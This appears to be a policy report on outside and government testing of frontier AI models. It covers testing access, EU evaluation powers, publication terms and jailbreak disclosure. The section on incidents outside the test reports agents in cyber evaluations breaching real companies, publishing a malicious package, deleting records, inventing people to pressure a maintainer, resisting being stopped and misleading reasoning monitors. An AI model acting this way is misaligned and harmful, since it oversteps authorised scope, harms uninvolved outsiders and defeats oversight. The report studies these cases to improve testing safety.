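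The order of testing also affects how much time each institute gets. If a developer allows 30 days for government tests and the American review takes the first 25, UK AISI gets five days unless the developer delays its launch. A short delay for security reasons could reduce a proper evaluation to a quick check.

The American government can also issue orders as well as requests. According to RUSI, it told Anthropic in an export-control directive of 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. On that wording, British government testers would have lost access too, whatever Anthropic had agreed with them.

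### What classified testing adds

A private biologist can check a model's answer against the published literature, but a government weapons specialist may also know which published methods fail, or recognise a detail that has never been public. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude in 2024 to see whether it would reveal sensitive nuclear information. An evaluation organisation without clearance couldn't have run that test, because its staff wouldn't have known which answers were dangerous.

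Classified testing requires either a copy of the model on the government's computers or a developer whose own computers and staff are cleared to handle the questions. Sending a copy of the weights to a government building creates another place where somebody could steal them. But a building designed to protect state secrets should be harder to break into than a small nonprofit's office, and its staff have more to lose by leaking.

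The developer may learn less from a classified test than from an ordinary one. If government testers find that a model correctly explains an unpublished step in making a weapon, but can't reveal which step, they may only be able to tell the developer that the model failed a safety test in a broad area. Engineers could then block the whole area, which would frustrate legitimate scientists, or guess at narrower restrictions and miss the dangerous answer. The developer can employ a few people with clearance to hear the details, but they can't share them with colleagues who lack it.

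### Records, other agencies and disputes

Government bodies are subject to public-records laws, which don't normally apply to evaluation organisations. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records. The Act exempts classified material and confidential commercial information, which would probably cover a model's weights and design. But officials have to consider each request, and a requester can challenge a refusal in court. Britain's act also has exemptions, but the one for commercial interests applies only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

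Moving model testing from the Commerce Department to the White House could limit which test records the American public can request. A federal appeals court held in 1996 that the National Security Council isn't an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. If the council kept the records, developers would have less reason to fear a request, and journalists would have a harder time finding out what the tests had shown.

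Sharing models between agencies creates different risks. TRAINS brings in expertise, but every agency that receives a helpful-only model is another place it could leak from, and some agencies could have their own uses for it. The NSA's work includes breaking into foreign networks, and a model that finds software flaws without refusing would help with that. The "use" requirements mentioned in the June order could prevent the NSA from using the model this way, for example by limiting it to evaluation during the 30 days, but the White House has not published the rules.

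A government can also be a developer's customer or its opponent in court. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still unresolved in May, when the company's renegotiated agreement with CAISI became public, so Anthropic was giving sensitive models to one part of the government while fighting another in court.

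RUSI points out that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. Companies on good terms with the government also have a reason to agree, since giving it early access may help them win contracts. A signature on a voluntary agreement is therefore weak evidence that the developer likes its terms, though these pressures don't make the tests less accurate.

### The Commission's power to evaluate models

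Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models without the developer's consent. The table compares its position with the voluntary arrangements.

| | CAISI's agreements | June 2026 order | UK AISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreements with developers | Executive order and voluntary framework | Voluntary cooperation | AI Act |
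| Main subject | National security | Hacking ability | Security risks from advanced AI | Legal compliance and systemic risk |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Often before release | When the Act's conditions are met |
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by risking a fine |

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, evaluate a model for two reasons. The Office can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

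Article 92 gives the Commission an investigative power, unlike CAISI's regular cooperation with developers. It doesn't create a routine test before every launch, so the Commission may see a dangerous model much later than CAISI does. The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue about the developer's own tests and safeguards. If it then wants access, its request must include the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

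The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the practical rules. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for an API, source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access the developer's employees have. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a request for the weights would be hard to justify if prompting could answer the question.

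The regulation also addresses some of the limits that weaken voluntary tests. The Commission can set a minimum speed and volume of use, and the developer may not impose technical restrictions that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. For example, a cap of 100 runs a day would be hard to defend if the Commission needed 3,000 runs in a week.

In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market. It needs an initial finding that the developer has broken the law and evidence of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The American order rules out a general approval system, and CAISI has no comparable power of its own.

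### What binds the Commission and its experts?

The Commission can require a developer to turn off any logging that would track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. The Commission then has to watch for stolen logins itself.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. EU treaty law also forbids officials from revealing professional secrets, even after they leave their jobs.

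The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through public procurement. These experts have the same duties of secrecy and deletion, and must declare their interests. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have, or can use, suitable security procedures. An academic or other small tester could therefore presumably meet the condition by working on somebody else's secure system. The Commission names no certificate or minimum set of controls in the regulation, so it has left itself about as much discretion as the Code of Practice leaves to developers.

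When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule covers contracts with any developer, not only the one under investigation, so it could count against the most experienced evaluators. Apollo Research, for example, began paid or unpaid work inside OpenAI in late 2026. The Commission doesn't have to reject an expert because of such contracts. If it rejected everyone who had them, it would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

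A developer can object to an expert, with reasons, but can't veto the choice. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information or whose independence is in serious doubt. By contrast, OpenAI reportedly approves each member of many of the outside teams that test its models.

The Commission's test material may be harder to keep secret if a case leads to a proposed fine, because the developer then has a right to see the evidence. Named lawyers and technical experts from outside the developer can read unredacted documents from the file, if necessary at the Commission's premises, but they can't pass them on to the developer. The right doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents, but the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. If its case depended on a secret set of questions, it might have to show some of them to the developer's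 representatives and then replace them.

RUSI reports that developers are also reluctant to give the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A developer that tells CAISI about a weakness may get help fixing it, but the Commission could use the same information to help build a case against the developer. The Commission can compel a developer to provide a model, but it will have more difficulty getting the informal explanations that staff give to testers they trust.

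American export controls could also block access. If the US government barred all foreign nationals from using a model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and the Commission demanded access to the same model, the developer would have to break American law or risk a European fine unless one of the governments backed down.

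## What happens when a model acts outside the test?

Most security terms are meant to stop people from taking or misusing a model. They do little when the model attacks a stranger's computer during an authorised test, because nobody has stolen anything and the victim has usually never heard of the test. Hurel and colleagues list this danger as model misbehaviour but leave it out of their study. In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that agents in its own testing had breached Hugging Face, two sets of incidents in outside testing came to light, one at UK AISI and the other in test environments built by Irregular.

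### UK AISI leaves the internet on

UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times across a new cyber range and an older one to compare the two. In each run, an agent (a model that uses software tools and works through many steps by itself) had to break into simulated machines and find a hidden piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

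Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left behind.

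In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The institute relied on general security monitoring because it had no system for watching the test as it ran.

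The instructions had gaps. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. UK AISI hadn't told them to avoid manipulating people, since earlier models had not clearly needed such a rule. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. These flaws explain only part of the agents' behavior, because some went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

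### Irregular leaves it on by mistake

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional company's network to find a hidden item. The models were supposed to have no internet access, and were told so in their prompts, but they did have it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

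In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database. In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

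Anthropic found these cases by searching 141,006 old test runs. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic initially reached two victims, and neither had noticed anything.

The first search missed some runs. In August, while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth case from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

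OpenAI, Meta and Google learned from Irregular that their models had acted outside the test. OpenAI's model exploited a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Insider.gr's *Η Irregular στο επίκεντρο των περιστατικών με «ανεξέλεγκτα» μοντέλα AI* reports that Meta's model compromised an outside service and that a spokesperson promised a full account once the company had all the facts. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one company shared its name with a fictional target and that Gemini entered the other two companies' systems using publicly available login details.

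| Test and model | When | Who was harmed or targeted | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | Open-source maintainers and other GitHub users; no lasting harm found | UK AISI, 28 July | 4 August |
| Irregular: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, research model | April or later | Three organisations, plus others that installed the package | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July |
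| Irregular: early Opus 4.6 | January | At least one organisation | Anthropic, August | September |
| Irregular: OpenAI model | May | One website | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Irregular: Meta model | May | One outside service | Irregular | Early August |
| Irregular: Gemini | May | Three companies | Irregular, which told Google in late July | 18 September |

The May dates come from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which puts all of Irregular's incidents in that month. That can't be right for Anthropic's incidents, because the earliest happened in January. If the same fault caused them all, nobody noticed it for about six months.

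### Counting each incident once

The disclosures overlap. UK AISI's 19 actions include the two by GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI described on 4 August and the 17 by Mythos 5. Mythos 5's malicious package is a separate case because it came from a test at Irregular.

The Irregular cases are harder to count. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the disclosures describe one underlying issue from a single test scenario, and that several customers' models attacked the same real domain. But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Both companies can be right that the cause was the same, an internet connection that should have been closed, but that cause could still have produced several break-ins.

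The companies' own figures add up to nine victims: four for Anthropic, one each for OpenAI and Meta, and three for Google. If OpenAI's case, Meta's case and one of Google's all involved the domain that Opus 4.7 attacked, the total falls to six. Irregular could settle this by publishing a count, but it hasn't. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of making several compromises sound like one.

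In early August, Irregular also declined to say whether other clients had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then. Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal had reported the story first. It then said it hadn't gone public because its safety measures had worked, as Gemini stopped each time it identified a company as real (Financial Express, *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*).

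The fact that Gemini stopped isn't a convincing reason for silence, because it had already got into the systems and might not stop next time. When Anthropic reran its research model from various points in the attack, the model usually carried on, so Anthropic now thinks the model's original decision to stop may have been luck. Three stops are better evidence than one, but other developers and testers still needed to know about the open connection.

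### Scope and isolation

The developer and tester have to agree on a test's scope, and then somebody has to explain it to the model. Anthropic believed that Irregular's environment was sealed. A one-page record of each test, signed by both sides, could state whether the machines can reach the internet, who controls the connection and which systems the model may attack. Irregular has promised a clearer process for agreeing on these details.

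Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends using instructions in the model's prompt, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the model turns out to have internet access. The claim would then be false, leaving it unclear what else is false.

Clear instructions help with some models. When Anthropic reran parts of Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic supplied unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. A tester therefore can't substitute a well-written prompt for a closed connection.

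As a basic check, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the test machine before each run and confirm that the attempt fails. Testers should also make sure that no real company has the fictional target's name. Irregular normally does this but missed an obscure website, and someone can register a new domain at any time, so it now wants to repeat the check before each run. A tester could also register the fictional target's domain for a few dollars a year.

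Anthropic now asks partners to have the model try to break out of the test environment, under close human supervision and with no internet connection, before the real test begins. Partners should also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the test environment.

All this takes time, which testers often lack. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure for the incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Short testing periods make tests less safe as well as less informative. A contract could reduce the pressure by starting the testing period only after both sides have checked the isolation.

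### Credentials the model finds

Anthropic requires its partners to keep its API keys outside the test environment so that the model can't take them. That wouldn't have protected the login details that models found on the internet or took from victims. Contracts should forbid the model to use any login the tester didn't supply. If the model finds another login, they should require the tester to tell its owner, who can then change it.

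The records of a run may also contain data the model took. If an agent copies a customer database, the customers' details could end up in the transcript, which the tester, the developer and later investigators may all read. The tester should store the original securely for investigators, who need it, and give everyone else a version without the personal data.

### Live monitoring and stop conditions

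Reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards is a poor way to find rare events. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample. Its first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99^6), and a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

Live monitoring can do better because there is usually plenty of time to step in. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. But Irregular points out that ordinary security software raises an alarm at nearly everything a model does in a hacking test. Monitoring has to account for the scope of the exercise to distinguish an attack on a simulated server from an attack on a real one.

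Monitors shouldn't rely too much on a model's account of its actions. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed Mythos 5's package, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A network log showing a connection to an outside address is harder to dispute.

The parties should agree beforehand on conditions that automatically end a run. Sensible conditions would include any connection to a system outside the scope, any sign that the model has reached a real organisation, and the discovery that the target is offline. Anthropic's review of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's test, published on 23 October, found that the model was very hard to stop once it had started attacking, even if someone told it that real people were involved (Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026)).

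The model also needs a way to stop. In the January case, Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. If an exercise ends only when the model captures a flag, a cautious model has no good option. Adding a "report a problem and quit" command would take the tester almost no effort.

### Who must hear about it, and how soon?

Anthropic halted its tests on Thursday 23 July but didn't tell Irregular until Monday 27 July. Other developers' models could have kept using the same faulty environments during those four days, though none is reported to have done harm in that time. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. UK AISI detected its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August.

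These delays are short compared with the months in which nobody noticed anything, but some were avoidable. Whoever suspects that a model has got out should warn the other party the same day, even before knowing the details, so that both can stop similar tests. If the tester has other clients using the same environment, it should also warn them. The contract between the developer and the tester has to explicitly allow the tester to do so, because a confidentiality clause might otherwise prevent it.

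Victims should be told next about the break-in, because they may need to change passwords or warn their own customers. Anthropic told its first victims, or tried to, within four days of starting its search. A deadline of 24 to 72 hours after identifying a victim would be reasonable. A public account can wait until the victims have fixed the security hole, but it should still have a set date. Otherwise, a developer can wait until a newspaper finds out, as Google did.

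### Who pays?

Martin noted in August that legal liability remained unresolved. None of the companies has published the part of its contract that deals with harm to outsiders, so it isn't known whether Irregular or its clients would have to pay. Anthropic wrote that it was fixing the problems as if it alone were responsible, but it meant this as a way to learn from mistakes and didn't promise to compensate anyone.

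Suppose a tester leaves a connection open, and the resulting break-in costs a small company $500,000. The tester's contract with the developer limits the tester's liability to its $100,000 fee. That limit can settle how the two share the cost, but it can't bind the company, which never signed the contract and may reasonably try to recover the money from either of them.

There is a good case for having the developer pay the victim first and then recover what it can from the tester. The developer trained the model, agreed to remove its safeguards and usually has far more money. Its best objection is that it can't inspect every tester's network, and that a tester who pays nothing has less reason to be careful. Requiring the tester to pay a moderate share, covered by insurance, would give it some reason to be careful without bankrupting a small organisation after one mistake. The case is harder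 to make for UK AISI, because it chose to leave internet access on and a developer could fairly expect the British government to pay.

Either side would need good records to show whose controls failed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether they could reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, logins and outside contacts from their logs, and to account for the answer in their contracts and insurance.

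### What has changed since July?

Anthropic has made the most specific changes. By 31 August it had resumed external cyber evaluations, at most 39 days after it halted them. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. OpenAI promised in August to review its terms and to bring government institutes, evaluators and other developers together, but it announced no new rules at the time. UK AISI described changes it was still making.

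| Term | Anthropic's practices for partners | Topics OpenAI said it would review | UK AISI's planned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt | Agreeing on scope | Limits set in advance; checks that the task is solvable |
| Isolation | No internet by default; checked before every evaluation | Isolation and requests for internet access | Finer network controls; internet access needs a reason |
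| Credentials | API keys kept outside the test environment | Credential handling | Not mentioned |
| Monitoring | Continuous, covering reasoning, actions and network use | Monitoring | Live monitoring of each test |
| Stopping | End the run and alert a person if it leaves its scope | Stop conditions | Ability to block actions during a run |
| Notification | Not mentioned | Clearer processes, with no deadline given | Not mentioned |
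| Liability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The published changes would probably have prevented most of these incidents, but they cover little of what the parties owe each other, or a victim, after one happens. UK AISI contacted GitHub and the others affected before it published its report, so its practice was better than its list of changes suggests.

Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber tests safely, including standards for internet access, but doesn't appear to have published it by early November. Bloomberg wrote at that time that Lahav had disclosed few technical details. He described the fix as "very straightforward" and said the company had made it the same day. A critic quoted by The Record complained that an outsider couldn't check anything in the report Irregular published in August. The outside investigations may be more informative. Anthropic has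 given METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and UK AISI plans a METR review of its own incident.

Anthropic's practices apply in full only to cyber tests. The company plans to extend them, and a later case suggests that it should. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data. The agents came from an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, involving a company called Trajectory Labs. Evidently, any test that gives a capable agent tools and an internet connection can go wrong in this way, even if the test isn't about hacking.

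### Could a simulation replace the live internet?

Irregular and UK AISI both defend giving models some internet access during tests. Real attackers search the web and download tools, so a model tested without internet access may look less dangerous than it is.

The agents in UK AISI's test needed the internet mainly for downloads. The institute could have kept copies of common tools on a local server, or allowed downloads from approved sites while blocking new accounts, messages and uploads. An agent that needed an unusual tool would have had to work without it, and its score might have been a little too low, but that seems a minor drawback. UK AISI was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

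Simulation works less well for finding out how a model behaves when it could hurt someone. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built so that it could not be solved within its scope, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But in a simulated version of the package incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet.

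Better simulations may make the confusion worse, because they give a model more reason to suspect that a real website is a replica. Anthropic's research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and wrongly decided that it was on a complete replica, although most of the evidence suggested it was real.

UK AISI did learn from the live internet, where it saw the clearest case it had seen of a model deceiving real people without being prompted to. But the test imposed on software maintainers who hadn't agreed to take part, and they could easily have been less careful.

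Testers could instead ask the owners of real systems for permission. Many companies already invite hackers to attack them under agreed rules, and some might accept a supervised model. Testers could measure hacking ability in a sealed range, then do a few live runs against willing companies, with a person watching throughout. The live runs would have to be few, because watching twenty runs of 20 hours each would take one person 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work.

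## Who decides what testers may publish?

Anyone who tests a public model can usually publish the results without asking its developer. Testers of unreleased models have normally signed a confidentiality agreement, so the developer sees their findings before the public does and may be able to block publication.

### From discovery to print

METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went through company review in at most five days. METR got an early checkpoint on 4 November and what became the final one on 7 November. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results, so METR ran its tests again. It sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November and published the report on 19 November, after OpenAI's legal and communications staff had approved it. The short review kept the findings timely but left little time to dispute any cuts.

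If a tester finds a flaw that needs fixing, the developer has to reproduce and repair it, and ideally the tester then tries again. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case where the last step was missing. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the repair. UK AISI couldn't properly test the final version, so although the flaw was reported independently, the public has only OpenAI's word that it was fixed.

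The finding may then appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, or in a report by the tester. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI shows evaluators its summary of their work so they can check the facts, but has the final say over the system card. A separate report by the tester lets readers compare the two accounts. After the review of gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. METR later published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's responses.

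### What is the developer checking for?

Companies can help by checking drafts for factual errors. METR sent four companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) a week before publication and made small corrections in response, but it did not need their approval to publish.

A check for trade secrets protects the developer, and its effect on the reader depends on what is removed. Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: details and exact wording from a checklist of assurances OpenAI gave, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

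Some details are dangerous to publish, regardless of who owns them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help people exploit them. The developer isn't always the best judge of which details are dangerous. For example, a biologist on the testing team may know better than the developer's lawyers which sentence in a transcript would help someone make a weapon.

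Letting the developer approve the conclusions is much harder to justify, because the developer can then decide what the test found. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report only for confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of that review. But METR also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI kept to the understanding, but a new manager there could have read the contract more strictly.

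Keeping information secret can weaken a conclusion that rests on it. METR judged the model to be low-risk partly because of assurances from OpenAI that METR hadn't verified. It could summarise most of them, such as the assurance that OpenAI hadn't trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. But it could say only that OpenAI had shared confidential information relevant to the assumptions behind METR's forecast of future models, so readers of the forecast couldn't judge this part of its basis.

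### Who could publish without approval?

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of outside testing covers publication terms. Its table gives the developers' own accounts, which may omit terms in individual contracts.

| Developer and model | When testers could publish | What the developer published or controlled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Without approval if they tested the released model; otherwise after approval | Its own summary, with the final say over the system card |
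| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | After review and possible redaction | Its own summary |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated | Reports written internally |
| xAI, Grok-4 | After review or possible redaction | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Without approval, once the model was public | Not stated |

On paper, Z.ai had the most permissive terms, which let outside testers publish without its approval. But the tester it named, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is subordinate to a Chinese ministry and may still have needed the government's approval.

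Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, what testers may publish can depend on which version of a model they tested. Testers may use their work in non-commercial research only after OpenAI has reviewed the publication and approved it in writing. The excerpts define a model as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date, and the definition covers individual versions and snapshots. Under another excerpt, testers do not have to keep results from the public version of OpenAI's technology confidential.

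Suppose a tester finds that a helpful-only model gives workable help with 30% of a set of dangerous tasks, while the version with safeguards helps with 1%. After the launch, the tester can repeat the second test on the public product and publish the 1% result. Publishing the 30% result still requires OpenAI's approval, because customers never get the helpful-only version. The reassuring result is therefore easier to publish, even if no one tries to suppress bad news.

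The excerpts also include a clause that makes the terms of the agreement confidential. It might prevent a tester from telling readers how much control the developer had over a report. OpenAI partly solved this problem by publishing the excerpts itself, and it also let METR disclose that OpenAI's approval was necessary.

METR's terms have varied a good deal, even within a single year:

| METR report | Could a company block it? | What else could a company do? |
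|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Yes, where it relied on non-public information | Review the whole report |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No | Leave the project silently, or remove its own non-public information |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes | Review the whole report |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Not the overall conclusions | Redact any non-public information |

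The May terms were a clear improvement over the earlier ones, but in June METR again needed OpenAI's approval for a test of a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR may have had a stronger position in May because its report covered four companies. If one had withdrawn, METR could still have published a report on the other three, whereas the GPT-5.6 Sol report depended on OpenAI alone.

### Findings that could help an attacker

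The usual way to handle a working jailbreak is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed time. The practice comes from software security, where Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. This gives users time to install the fix, and the maker can't ignore the report indefinitely.

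A tester doesn't have to keep everything secret in the meantime. UK AISI reported that a universal jailbreak existed for GPT-5.5 and that experts needed six hours to find it. This gives the public a good idea of how strong the safeguards are without helping anyone get past them. METR has also reported that staff who spent three weeks at each company attacking the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents found several new vulnerabilities at both.

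Biological detail needs different treatment because fixing the model does not make it safe to publish. If a model correctly explains an obscure step in making a pathogen more dangerous, the developer can stop the model from repeating the explanation, but the explanation will still work. The tester can publish a score, the general type of task and a comparison with human experts, but the transcript should stay secret even after the fix.

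In hacking tests, a model may discover an unknown flaw in real software. The model's developer can't fix it, so the tester has to tell whoever maintains the software, and the confidentiality agreement has to allow this. If a model finds 40 such flaws and their maintainers have repaired only 10 by the launch date, the system card could give the total, describe those 10, and add the others as they are repaired. The tester could also publish a hash of each withheld finding, which would keep the details hidden but let the tester prove later that it had the finding at the time.

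### Where the comparison with software fails

A software maker can often find and replace the faulty lines of code, but an AI developer usually can't point to the weights that make a model vulnerable to a jailbreak. The developer can add a filter or train the model further, but either may block one wording and leave a slightly different one working, as Nathan Labenz found with his prompt for GPT-4 Turbo. Further training can also change the model's other behaviour, so a careful developer would have to repeat other tests.

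It is also hard to tell whether a repair worked, because a model's answers vary and a jailbreak may succeed only some of the time. If a bypass still works in one of 20 attempts on average, a tester who tries it 20 times after the repair has about a 36% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.95^20). The tester would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. UK AISI's lack of access to the final version of GPT-5.5 therefore matters more than it would for a simple software bug, where one attempt might be enough.

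A weakness found in one company's model may also affect models from other companies. In 2023 researchers led by Andy Zou at Carnegie Mellon University developed jailbreaks using open models and found that some also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. They told the companies before publishing. Academics working with public models are free to give such warnings, but an evaluation organisation that finds a jailbreak in one company's unreleased model may breach its contract by warning another company. A sensible contract would let the tester share the jailbreak with other affected developers without naming the model where it was first found.

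Some downloaded copies of an open model will never receive a fix, however long testers wait to publish. Withholding the bypass still slows down people who lack the skill to find it themselves, but it does little against a capable attacker.

These differences weaken the case for publishing full details when a deadline expires. A company that learns its email software has an unrepaired flaw can switch the software off, but ordinary people can't protect themselves from a stranger who uses a model to plan an attack. Under a better rule, testers would keep the method secret when the deadline expires but publish the flaw's existence, its severity and the developer's failure to fix it, which would still put pressure on the developer. The industry had no settled rules of this kind in August 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum listed protocols for sharing findings among the things the field still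 had to create.

### What government testers publish

In 2024, the American and British institutes published detailed reports on their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, including methods and scores. By May 2026, CAISI had published detailed results for only a few of its more than 40 evaluations.

CAISI has published some of its fullest criticism about models whose developers had no say. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which anyone could download, and concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek and had no DeepSeek secrets to protect. A reader who compared this evaluation with the short published accounts of CAISI's work on American models could easily mistake a difference in how much CAISI published for a difference in safety. The evaluation also suited the American government,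 which wants to promote American models, though that doesn't make its measurements wrong.

UK AISI has published results about named models, including a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and the model's ability to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. It has also published trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, whose charts plot models' success against their release dates, for hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and for skills related to self-replication and AI research. A trend chart can show how fast the danger is growing without revealing a test question or exposing one company to criticism, but it is much less useful to someone deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to use in a hospital.

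Classified questions and answers stay secret, and some other government findings may reach the public only through a developer's system card. OpenAI counted CAISI and UK AISI among GPT-5's outside testers, and it has the final say over what its system cards contain. A government could create an independent public record by publishing a one-page summary for every model it tested, stating what it tested, the broad result and whether the developer had fixed any serious problem. It could withhold the page until the model's release and leave out anything classified.

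### Does the veto bias the record?

The developer chooses the testers and can often control what they publish. Critics can reasonably object that this makes models look safer than they are, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose ten testers examine a model and three find serious problems. If the developer blocks two of those reports, readers see one bad result among eight instead of three among ten.

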